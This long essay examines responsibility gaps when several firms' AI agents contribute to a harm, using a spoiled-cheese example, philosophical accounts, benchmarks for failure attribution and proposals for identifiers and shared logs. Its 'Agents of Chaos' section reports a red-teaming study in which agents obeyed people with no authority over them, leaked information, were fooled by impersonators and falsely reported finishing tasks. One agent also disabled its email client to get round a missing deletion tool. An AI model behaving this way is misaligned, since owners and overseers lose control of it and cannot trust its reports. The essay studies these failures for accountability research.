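Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern. Peter Königs is close to the second group. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he allows that gaps may exist but asks exactly when they arise and what would be bad about them.

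According to Königs, a responsibility gap exists only if the machine's autonomy is why no one is to blame. Like Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, he thinks unpredictability does not excuse carelessness. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame if it injures bystanders, and so is one who wanted to hurt someone. Gaps can therefore arise only if everyone took due care and meant no harm.

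The most common complaint about responsibility gaps, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share, is that people who can avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that others may still justly blame careless people, make them pay and punish them, which gives them a reason to take care. He adds that it may be fair to make even a blameless person pay for damage she caused. If the victims are compensated and the risks are as low as they should be, it is hard to see what harm the missing blame does. Some people will want to blame someone and find no one to blame, but Königs finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness in the world for their sake.

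Marc Champagne argues in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that Königs's position contradicts itself. He compares a gap that bothers no one to a calamity that bothers no one, reasoning that responsibility is good, so its absence must be bad. This seems too quick, because Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that some accidents are no one's fault. Champagne also argues that a maker's carelessness is irrelevant when a machine makes truly free decisions, since the maker had no say in them. But he grants that people could refrain from releasing such machines, so one can still trace blame to the release.

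Königs's own concessions are a bigger problem for his argument. He admits that it is hard to say how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires, and that people will sometimes escape blame they deserve. He treats this as a problem of knowledge, since a responsible person exists even if no one can identify her. But the effect on incentives is nearly the same as if no one were responsible. If the wholesaler and the warehouse company each expect that no one will find out who should have checked the temperature, each has less reason to check it. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, where this uncertainty is likely to be worst.

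It is also difficult to decide what counts as due care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. They accept such failures if the risk is as low as technology allows and the design protects each person as well as reducing the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this may leave engineers to set the standard, and engineers can honestly believe they did enough when the public would reasonably disagree. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence. Their objection is a good reason to let outsiders help set the standard, but it does not show that a blameless accident is bad once the standard is right.

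Königs's argument is strongest about culpability. It mostly doesn't apply to moral accountability, because a patient can want to know why she received a diagnosis even if everyone involved was careful.

### Choices that no one should have to bear

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations that no decision can fully resolve. For example, a doctor with time to save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty about the other.

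People cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which takes some self-deception. They can accept responsibility for it, which may bring guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate it, as two farmers do when they let an arbitrator divide a disputed field. Delegation often moves the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users traumatic material by looking at it themselves. Present-day machines probably do not suffer in this way, so Danaher thinks handing them some tragic choices would reduce the total burden. This works only if people don't trace the blame back to whoever delegated the choice.

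Ezio Di Nucci rejects that last step. Hospital managers who divide money between treatments are responsible for the allocation, and he sees no reason why letting a machine decide should change this. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be fully justified even if the choice itself has no clearly right answer, and that it may be unfair to blame anyone for a tragic outcome. If such blame is unfair, however, the managers would also have been blameless without the machine. The machine may still spare them guilt and other people's anger.

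Firms can also use the argument as an excuse. Danaher discusses Facebook, which accepted no responsibility for past anti-semitic advertising categories on its platform, citing the complexity of its algorithm. He wants organisations to show openly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it. That requirement would exclude the cold-store example, where the temperature was wrong and no important values were in conflict.

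His proposal has a drawback even for real tragedies. He thinks an opaque system is sometimes better, because a transparent one forces people to face exactly what they traded away. Opacity may comfort the managers, but no one could tell a patient who loses a treatment why she lost it. Nor is opacity needed to spare people blame. The managers could say that they had two good options, explain how the system weighed them, and still not deserve punishment.

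### Answering without being at fault

People might also close a gap by choosing to take responsibility. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener assumes that gaps exist and asks whether someone could take responsibility just by saying so, much as people can give permission by consenting. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener prefers that people take on a duty to answer to the victims after the harm.

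His version avoids the objection that a commander can't make herself blameworthy by volunteering, just as an innocent person doesn't become guilty by confessing to a crime. A commander can still promise to answer questions, and she then owes the answers. The weakness is that she can also decline to promise. The wholesaler's lawyers would probably advise it to promise nothing, especially if the agent vendor and the warehouse company were keeping quiet too.

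Kiener's later paper does not depend on anyone volunteering. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if

- she caused it, and
- she already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

For Kiener, someone can be answerable for a harm without having done anything wrong. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that this had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account, even a short one, of what happened from his side and an assurance that he took care. If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, Kiener looks for people in a similar position among the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users who contributed. Several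 of them may be answerable at once, and he thinks the real difficulty is how to deal with so many.

The driver's case is persuasive, but the driver knows what happened on the road, whereas each answerable party in a chain of firms may know only its own part. The tool provider, the wholesaler and the warehouse company could each write to the shopper that they took care and are sorry. Kiener allows such short answers, since he does not require a detailed explanation, but the shopper would still not know why no one noticed the temperature. Defenders of responsibility gaps can also accept everything Kiener says about answerability, because they usually claim that no one is to blame.

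In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze argues that computing professionals should try to make amends for harm their systems cause, as well as answer for it. His argument relies on moral entanglement, a connection through which a person should take responsibility for something that was not her fault. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window may rightly apologise and pay for it, even if she supervised him well, because she is his mother. Goetze thinks computing professionals have a comparable connection to the systems they design.

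This fits a long chain less well than a small team that builds one product. The model developer's engineers may have trained a model that thousands of other firms use, and may never have heard of the wholesaler. If designing part of a system is enough for entanglement, they owe amends for more harms than they could learn about. If a closer connection is necessary, many of the people who made the cold-store loss possible owe nothing. Individual designers also rarely have $430,000 or the authority to change what their employer sells. An engineer's apology might be decent and welcome, but one from a firm that could pay for the cheese and fix the agent would be more useful to the cooperative.

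## When many firms contribute and none does wrong

Suppose no one in the cold-store example used AI. A clerk at the tool provider copies 12°C from a faulty list, a buyer at the wholesaler passes the figure on by telephone, and a foreman at the warehouse sets the room to that temperature. The cheese still spoils, and it is just as hard to say who is to blame.

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each official caused and what each one willed.

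Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were developers who dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people who blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

Matthias's argument requires a machine that no one can predict, but it would apply even if one person built the machine and used it alone. Divided contributions are enough to create the problem of many hands, even when every part of the chain is predictable. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) likewise separates gaps that arise because an AI system is not a moral agent from those caused by how a group makes decisions. The two problems also need different remedies. Making the booking agent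 perfectly predictable would remove Matthias's worry about the cheese but could still leave several firms blaming one another.

AI agents can make the older problem worse. In a company, the chain of command helps settle who is ultimately responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems lack this help, because the agent that assigns the work has little access to the others' reasoning, while the agents that do the work lack the wider context.

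### Procedures that leave no one responsible

In 2011 the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees asked when a procedure can lead to an outcome for which no participant is responsible. They call such an outcome a responsibility void. As Braham and van Hees explain in *Voids or Fragmentation*, a later paper, they hold a person responsible for an outcome if

- she can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong,
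- her action was a cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring it about, and
- she had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to be such a cause.

A person can be responsible for an outcome without having the power to prevent it on her own. Even so, there can be responsibility voids, where no one is responsible for the outcome. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they miss each other because they pick different ones. Neither had a better choice available, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. One could object that they are responsible because they were already at fault for forgetting to name a place.

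In a more famous example, a hiring committee will interview a candidate if a majority thinks she is good at research, a majority thinks she is good at teaching, and a majority thinks she will do her share of administration. Each of the three members thinks she fails on a different one of these points. She wins every vote by two to one, so the committee interviews someone every member considers unsuitable. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded from a similar case that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have made the interview less likely by voting no on all three points. Their argument assumes that it is acceptable to vote against one's honest opinion.

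In 2011 Braham and van Hees concluded that responsibility voids arise only in conditions so unusual that they matter little. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, confirm their verdict on the hiring committee but prove that some other voting procedures produce voids even when members may vote dishonestly. Braham and van Hees later wrote that their reassuring arguments are not very convincing outside committees. This doubt applies to firms in a chain, which do not sit on a committee together.

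Their later paper also proves that if a procedure never leaves a void, and everyone responsible for an outcome is always responsible for exactly the same features of it, then one participant must be a dictator who can force any result. No firm in the cold-store example had that power. Braham and van Hees would rather accept that different people are responsible for different features. For example, the tool provider might answer for the wrong figure, and the warehouse company for the fact that no one checked the room against its contents. This seems reasonable, but it leaves the firms to argue about whose part was worse.

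### Three firms deciding in turn

Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In their model, each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier ones did. A participant is responsible for a bad outcome if, on its turn, it could have guaranteed a better outcome whatever the later participants did. There is a gap if a bad outcome can occur with no one responsible, and diffusion if it can occur with two or more participants responsible.

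Suppose a safeguard could have saved the cheese, but only if three firms cooperated. The tool provider would publish a safe temperature range for each food, separately from the figure its service returns. The wholesaler would have its agent attach the range to every booking. The warehouse company would have its booking agent refuse any temperature outside the range. The firms decide in that order whether to take part.

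| Tool provider | Wholesaler | Warehouse company | Cheese | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part | Takes part | Takes part | Safe | |
| Takes part | Takes part | Declines | Spoils | Warehouse company |
| Takes part | Declines | Either | Spoils | No one |
| Declines | Either | Either | Spoils | No one |

If only the warehouse company declines, it is responsible, because it could have guaranteed that the cheese stayed safe. If the wholesaler declines, it can say that it could not have guaranteed this, because the warehouse company might have declined anyway. The warehouse company can say that the safeguard was already useless by its turn. The same reasoning clears everyone if the tool provider declines. The cheese spoils in seven of the eight possible combinations of choices, and no one is responsible in six of those seven.

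Suppose instead that any one firm could save the cheese by checking the temperature itself. The cheese then spoils only if all three decline to check. Each could have prevented this, so all three are responsible, and diffusion replaces the responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion as undesirable because each party may leave the problem to the others and blame them afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, see an advantage in the same overlap, since several parties who can each prevent a harm act as a safety net for one another. That safety net surely matters more to the shopper who might eat the cheese than whether the blame can be neatly assigned.

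Changing the order in which people decide closes some responsibility gaps but not others. In many US states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. The gap remains if the governor decides first. The three-firm safeguard has the same structure, since any firm can veto it.

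Jiang and Naumov also prove that, even in this simple setting, checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard. Ten firms with two choices each can combine them in 1,024 ways, and each additional firm doubles that number. Checking for gaps belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than the class for diffusion. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

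These results depend heavily on the word "guaranteed". A tool provider that refuses to publish safe ranges makes the loss certain, yet it isn't responsible under the definition because another firm might also have refused. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another form of responsibility, under which the board and the governor are each responsible if each took an action that ensured the execution. The tool provider would also be responsible under Braham and van Hees's definition, because it would have been less likely to be a cause of the loss if it had published the ranges. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from a demanding definition. The harder cases are those where no firm had a better option, as when the two friends chose where to go.

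### Whether a group can be responsible

Putting more of the decisions under one company can close a gap. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories that take turns dumping waste, each into one of two lakes it can use. Any lake that receives two loads loses its fish. If one company runs the second and third factories, it can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever they die. If it runs the first and second instead, a gap remains. In the three-firm safeguard, only a merger of all three firms would close the gap.

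But a company also consists of many hands. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has something like beliefs and goals, and can act on both. Its beliefs can differ from its members' beliefs, as when the hiring committee judged the candidate suitable although none of its members did. To be responsible, a group must also meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and be able to make moral judgements and act on them. List thinks well-organised corporations can meet these conditions, for instance through procedures for deciding what is permissible.

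He illustrates the point with a ferry disaster. A commentator described the company as infected with sloppiness "from top to bottom", but the courts found no one as responsible as seemed right. Holding the company itself responsible might have avoided that shortfall. Within a single firm, holding the company responsible is a good answer. The wholesaler can be to blame for having no procedure for checking temperatures, even if no employee was assigned to create one.

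*No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes the spread of accountability within an organisation from its spread between organisations, and List's account helps much less with the second. The firms in the cold-store example have no shared way to form or correct a judgement. Each contract joins two of them, and each tool call passes on a request and a reply. The wholesaler wants cheap storage, the warehouse company wants to fill its rooms, and the tool provider may never have heard of the warehouse company. List says that a crowd of pedestrians is not a group agent, and that even workers who strike together usually remain individual agents. The firms in the chain have less in common than the strikers do. His test is whether we need to treat a group as an agent to explain its behaviour, and the firms' separate goals and actions explain the warm room well enough.

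Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that AI agents could form group agents much as people form corporations, with goals that differ from those of the individual agents. If so, a network that planned and divided its work for months might pass List's test, although a single exchange about cheese does not. The network would still need some way to pay for harm. List would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is a moral agent or someone has agreed to take over its liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that such agreements can fill a responsibility gap only by relying on norms of group responsibility that we must justify independently.

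### Responsibility for joining the chain

Even if the chain is not an agent, every firm in it decided how to take part. List holds that people can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the arrangement behind it. The wholesaler authorised its agent to act on an outside service's figures, and the warehouse company chose a booking agent that accepted any temperature. Thompson's questions about what each party caused and willed apply to those decisions as well as to the booking.

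Jiang and Naumov (2025) formalize this reply in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. They call a participant second-order responsible if it could have ensured that the outcome would not fall into a gap. Suppose the tool provider publishes its ranges and the wholesaler declines to attach them. If the wholesaler had attached them, either the cheese would have been safe or the warehouse company would have been responsible for its loss, so the wholesaler is second-order responsible. If the tool provider declines to publish them, no one is second-order responsible, but the tool provider is third-order responsible because it could have prevented that further gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each participant acts once and in turn, someone is always responsible at an order no higher than the number of participants.

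The proof would not much reassure a farmer who has lost $400,000 of cheese, who would learn from it only that the tool provider is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible for the responsibility gap. The ordinary version of the reply is better. Before firms connect their agents, they can agree who will check the temperature, just as the friends could have agreed on a place. A firm that could easily have raised the question and did not is plausibly to blame for that.

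This has two limits. A small firm may have had no reasonable alternative if it had to accept a large supplier's standard terms or do without the service. And no one would be to blame for how the firms joined the chain if they joined sensibly and assigned the check to one firm, but an error got through despite that firm's reasonable care.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

When many parties contribute to a failure, one person can also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the firms behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The AIhub essay adds that such operators also prevent many failures by quietly correcting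 the system's errors, and that others then credit the AI with the resulting reliability.

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the idea. The self-driving car hit her in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was at the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system drove, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

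In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had real control, since she could have watched the road, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But Uber had assigned her to watch, alone, a car that usually drove without help, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. The case against Vasquez therefore had some basis, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a death to which Uber's decisions had also contributed. There was no complete liability gap, because Uber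 settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. The prosecutor's conclusion concerned only criminal liability, so it does not show that Uber was morally blameless.

No one in the cold-store example was in Vasquez's position, but the wholesaler could easily put someone there by telling one clerk to approve all 50,000 bookings a year, or about 200 every working day. The next time cheese spoiled, the clerk would be the person who had approved the wrong temperature. To make the job fair, the wholesaler would have to give the clerk enough time, a second source for temperatures and the authority to refuse a booking.

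### What each firm can see

In the three-firm example, each firm knew what the earlier ones had decided. Without that knowledge, a firm may be able to prevent the harm but not know how. Naumov and Tao compare this to drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. If he draws the short one, he could have avoided it by picking the other, but it would be odd to blame him.

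Firms that supply parts of AI systems are often in Bob's position. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe systems that depend on several firms joined by flows of data. They call the limit of what a firm can see in such a chain its accountability horizon. A firm may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, most proposed rules assume that someone has the power to control the system, but often no single firm can legitimately answer for the result.

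*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example from language models. Each organisation in a supply chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, and sees only its own. The agent vendor might tell the logistics agent to trust data from approved services, and the wholesaler might tell it to complete bookings without delay. Either instruction could be sensible alone, but together they could make the agent less likely to question a figure of 12°C.

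*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know of a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know that it created a risk. The risk may also appear only when different firms' products work together. The reason matters for blame, because a supplier has a poor excuse for hiding a known danger but cannot disclose one it doesn't know about. If the danger comes from combining products, someone has to test them together, and the wholesaler is probably better placed to do that than the model developer.

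The wholesaler, too, can ask the tool provider how it checks its temperatures but may not know which other firms supply them. Contracts could require each firm to pass this information on, though the firm at the far end would still depend on every firm in between. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented few of the relationships between organisations in these chains, so little is known about how much most firms know about their own chains.

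## Finding out which firm's agent did what

The cold-store example came with a full account of what happened, from the wrong temperature to the spoiled cheese, but no one would have that account at the start of a real dispute. The cooperative would know only that its cheese had spoiled in a warm room, and it would have to find out the rest.

It would need to know which step caused the loss, which firm's agent took that step, and on whose authority. The answers can point to different firms. The warehouse company's booking agent set the room to 12°C, but on an instruction from the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler had authorised its agent to find suitable storage, and a room at 12°C was not suitable for soft cheese.

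*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, separates causal attribution (finding the agent whose action led to a failure) from principal attribution (tracing that agent to an accountable person or firm). It describes how principal attribution can fail even inside one organisation: an agent may act through a shared account, it may serve several people without anyone recording whose task it was doing, or the organisation may never have linked it to a named owner.

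### Where the records stop

Working out which agent did what is harder when the agents belong to different firms. Reid and colleagues describe a "broken attribution chain", in which each firm logs what its own agents do but no one can combine the logs into a single account. In the cold-store example, the firms might hold the following records.

| Firm | What its records probably show | What is missing |
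|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | A request about soft cheese and the reply of 12°C | Who would rely on the reply, and for what |
| Model developer | The text that went into and came out of the model, if it keeps this | Whether 12°C was right, and what happened next |
| Agent vendor | The agent's version, instructions and default settings | This particular booking, unless the wholesaler shares its log |
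| Wholesaler | The agent's goal, its request to the tool provider, the booking and the confirmation | Where the tool provider got 12°C, and whether the booking agent checked it |
| Warehouse company | The instruction, the room's setting and its temperature readings | Where the wholesaler's agent got 12°C |

Some information is lost each time a message passes from one firm to another. The tool provider's reply is a bare number, so the wholesaler cannot see which database or supplier it came from. When the wholesaler's agent passes the number on, the warehouse company cannot see that it came from an outside service or that no one had checked it. To the warehouse company, 12°C looks like the wholesaler's own decision. The wholesaler could also misread the confirmation it gets back as agreement that the room suits the cheese, when the booking agent had only agreed to supply a room.

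Even if all five firms handed over their logs, someone would have to match the entries. The tool provider might identify the request by an account number, the wholesaler by an order and the warehouse company by a room. If the agent vendor uses one account for all its customers, the tool provider can't tell that this request came from the wholesaler. Each firm might also suspect that another had edited its own log after the cheese spoiled.

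The cooperative and the shopper have none of these records. Courts can often order firms to disclose documents, and EU product liability law adds presumptions for claimants who struggle to prove their case, but courts cannot order firms to disclose records that were never kept.

### How well software finds the failing step

An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. They use programs to identify, from the record of a failed run, the agent at fault and the decisive step, usually the earliest mistake that decided the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first well-known test, Who&When, which contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the exact step was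 right 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results on the same test are now much better. *DeFA* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% in identifying the step, and it came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs. The method maps how later steps used information from earlier ones, then uses a language model to judge whether correcting a suspect step would have turned failure into success. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent overlooked an entry in it, and the final answer was wrong. The method correctly identified the second agent's oversight as the error. The cold-store case differs because the retrieved figure was wrong, and the log of the run would not show why.

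Finding the exact step is still hard in long runs. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found it 17.2% of the time. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested their own method on 1,140 runs that averaged 156 steps. The method found the exact step in at most 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36.2%.

Some published scores are far higher, but they come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's text runs, but in 27.1% of the natural failures in a different test, TraceElephant.

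*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a likely reason for part of this difference. In one group of 311 runs from Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that named the last step with any reasoning, ignoring its content, was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored between 99.7% and 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. A real dispute would not contain this clue, so the scores on natural failures are a better guide.

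TraceElephant also offers the closest comparison to a dispute between firms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built it from 220 failures, recording what each agent received as well as what it produced. With the full record, one method identified the right agent in about 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. A firm that sees only another firm's messages is in roughly the same position, and may not have all the outputs. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, have since reached 70.8% for the agent and 38.4% for the step on TraceElephant, using two different versions of a small model.

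A failure may also have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports on replays of 596 failed runs by airline and retail customer-service agents. A step put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing. The cold-store loss also came partly from an omission, since several firms could have checked the temperature and none did.

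Even when a decisive step exists, identifying it can depend on whose job it was to catch the error. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later checker that missed an earlier mistake it was supposed to catch. Luo and colleagues look for the earliest decisive mistake. In the cold-store example, that mistake is the tool provider's reply. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the failure could instead be attributed to the booking agent, but only if checking temperatures was its job, which the facts do not settle. A program's choice of decisive step may therefore depend on an assumption about whose job it was, which is what the firms are arguing about.

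Human experts also disagree. The experts who labelled TraceElephant worked independently at first, and their agreement about the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a set of 289 runs that experts labelled from more than one perspective. A court should probably treat an automated finding as a lead for investigators, especially after a long run.

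### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a case in which good records were not enough to establish who was to blame. The team set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to messaging, memory and tools. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could send email, run commands on their own virtual machines and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

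The resulting paper presents eleven case studies. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices to other agents. Some could be fooled by people posing as their owners. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In a conflict over keeping information confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client. It did not properly verify that the information was gone.

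Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls it, from non-owners, who only interact with it, and from the provider of the underlying model. When an agent harms its owner at a non-owner's request, there is an argument for holding each of the three responsible. The non-owner made a request he had no right to make. The owner decided what the agent could access and wrote its first instructions. The provider trained the model, and, as Reid and colleagues note, developers generally do not train models to question whether the person instructing them has authority. The owner might respond that she never agreed to the act, and the provider might respond that it did not choose the agent's permissions.

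Shapira and colleagues conclude that such behaviour raises unresolved questions about accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm, and they call on lawyers and policymakers to address them urgently. The study was exploratory and the researchers were trying to provoke failures, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. People also started most of the agents' actions. But the team ran the machines and published the full chat logs. If it is still unclear who should answer for an agent's act with that much evidence available, missing evidence cannot be the only problem.

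### Identifiers, signatures and shared logs

The simplest remedy is to give every agent a lasting identifier and link it to a named owner. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers for individual running agents, because two copies of the same agent may do different things. In a dispute, an identifier would help prove that a particular request came from the wholesaler's agent and not from another customer of the same vendor. Firms already have tools for this, including SPIFFE, a standard that gives a running program an identity others can check, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. But they lack a common layer that makes different vendors' systems work together. Reid and colleagues say no institution has clearly taken on that job.

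An identifier does not show what the agent was allowed to do. To record that, the wholesaler could issue a signed delegation. This is a statement of the agent's powers with a cryptographic mark that only the wholesaler can produce and anyone can verify. The statement might allow the agent to book storage between 2°C and 6°C, up to a set price, until the end of the month. If the agent passed work to another agent, it could pass on only the same powers or narrower ones. The warehouse company's software could then refuse a booking at 12°C. If it accepted one, the signed limit would be strong evidence that the wholesaler had not authorised the booking.

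Limited permissions are already common through OAuth, a standard for giving one program restricted access to another. Reid and colleagues recommend going further, with a signed chain of delegation that several firms can verify, but they do not report this as normal practice.

The timing of a permission also matters. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A dated record of each permission would prove that the company lowered the limit before the deal, but agency law would determine whether the seller could still hold the company to the deal.

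Shared logs would address the broken chain itself. Each firm would sign a record of its own agents' actions, and the system would link these records through common identifiers and reveal any later changes. The warehouse company could then prove that it received an instruction to use 12°C, and the tool provider could not change its reply to 4°C without detection. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the firm committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. If the tool provider signed a false entry at the time, the log would preserve it. Reid and colleagues say that firms sharing a platform could agree to build such logs.

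The most ambitious proposal comes from Blycha, Myint and colleagues in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. An employee might, for example, give an agent access to the company's account without having the power to commit the company to a purchase. The researchers propose registering each AI system and linking it to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms in real time and record the results.

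For the cheese booking, such a record could identify the wholesaler as the legal person behind its agent, along with the terms that covered the booking. This would be more useful to a court than proof that the agent had a valid login. But the system is only a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among the open questions. The limits they list include people and firms that stay outside the system, and liability that would still arise under ordinary common law.

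### What a complete log would leave open

If the firms behind the cheese booking had adopted all these measures, the cooperative could have a signed record within an hour. It would cover every step from the tool provider's reply to the warm room, so no firm could plausibly deny its part.

They could still argue about who should pay. The tool provider might say that it told customers in its terms to check its figures. The wholesaler might reply that a specialist service ought to know how cold to keep cheese. The warehouse company might say that it rents out rooms and does not give advice about food. No log can settle these disagreements, because they are about what each firm should have done.

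Records can still affect blame as well as identify who acted. They might reveal that the tool provider had ignored six complaints about wrong temperatures, or that someone at the warehouse company had switched off a warning. Either would help show that a firm knew of the danger. However, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was appropriate. Engineers might rerun the cheese booking and get the same warm room without learning whether anyone had considered which temperatures the agent should reject.

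Firms also have mixed motives for keeping good records, because a log can be evidence that a firm was careful or that it was careless, and the firm may not know in advance which it will be. Voluntary logging is therefore likely to be weakest in the cases where victims most need it, which is a good reason for shared platforms to require it.

Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the owner of a system, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. A contract can have a similar effect. The cooperative might be able to claim from the wholesaler without proving where the figure of 12°C came from. The wholesaler would then need the logs to recover the money from the tool provider or the warehouse company. The shopper has no contract with any of them, so she may need much more of the evidence herself.

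## When an agent's act counts as its user's or supplier's own act

Suppose the logs in the cold-store example prove that the wholesaler's agent reserved the warm room. The wholesaler could still say that it never asked for one. To make the wholesaler pay for the room, a court has to treat the agent's message as the wholesaler's own act, which lawyers call attribution.

The law has long treated some acts of a company's directors and employees as the company's own, because a company can't sign or say anything by itself. This attribution starts with something a person did, but when an AI agent acts there may be no such person. That causes little trouble for contracts, somewhat more for statements, and most for wrongs such as carelessness.

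### Contracts that no person reviewed

Long before today's AI models existed, US law established that programs can form contracts between the parties using them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an electronic agent covers any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or the terms they reached.

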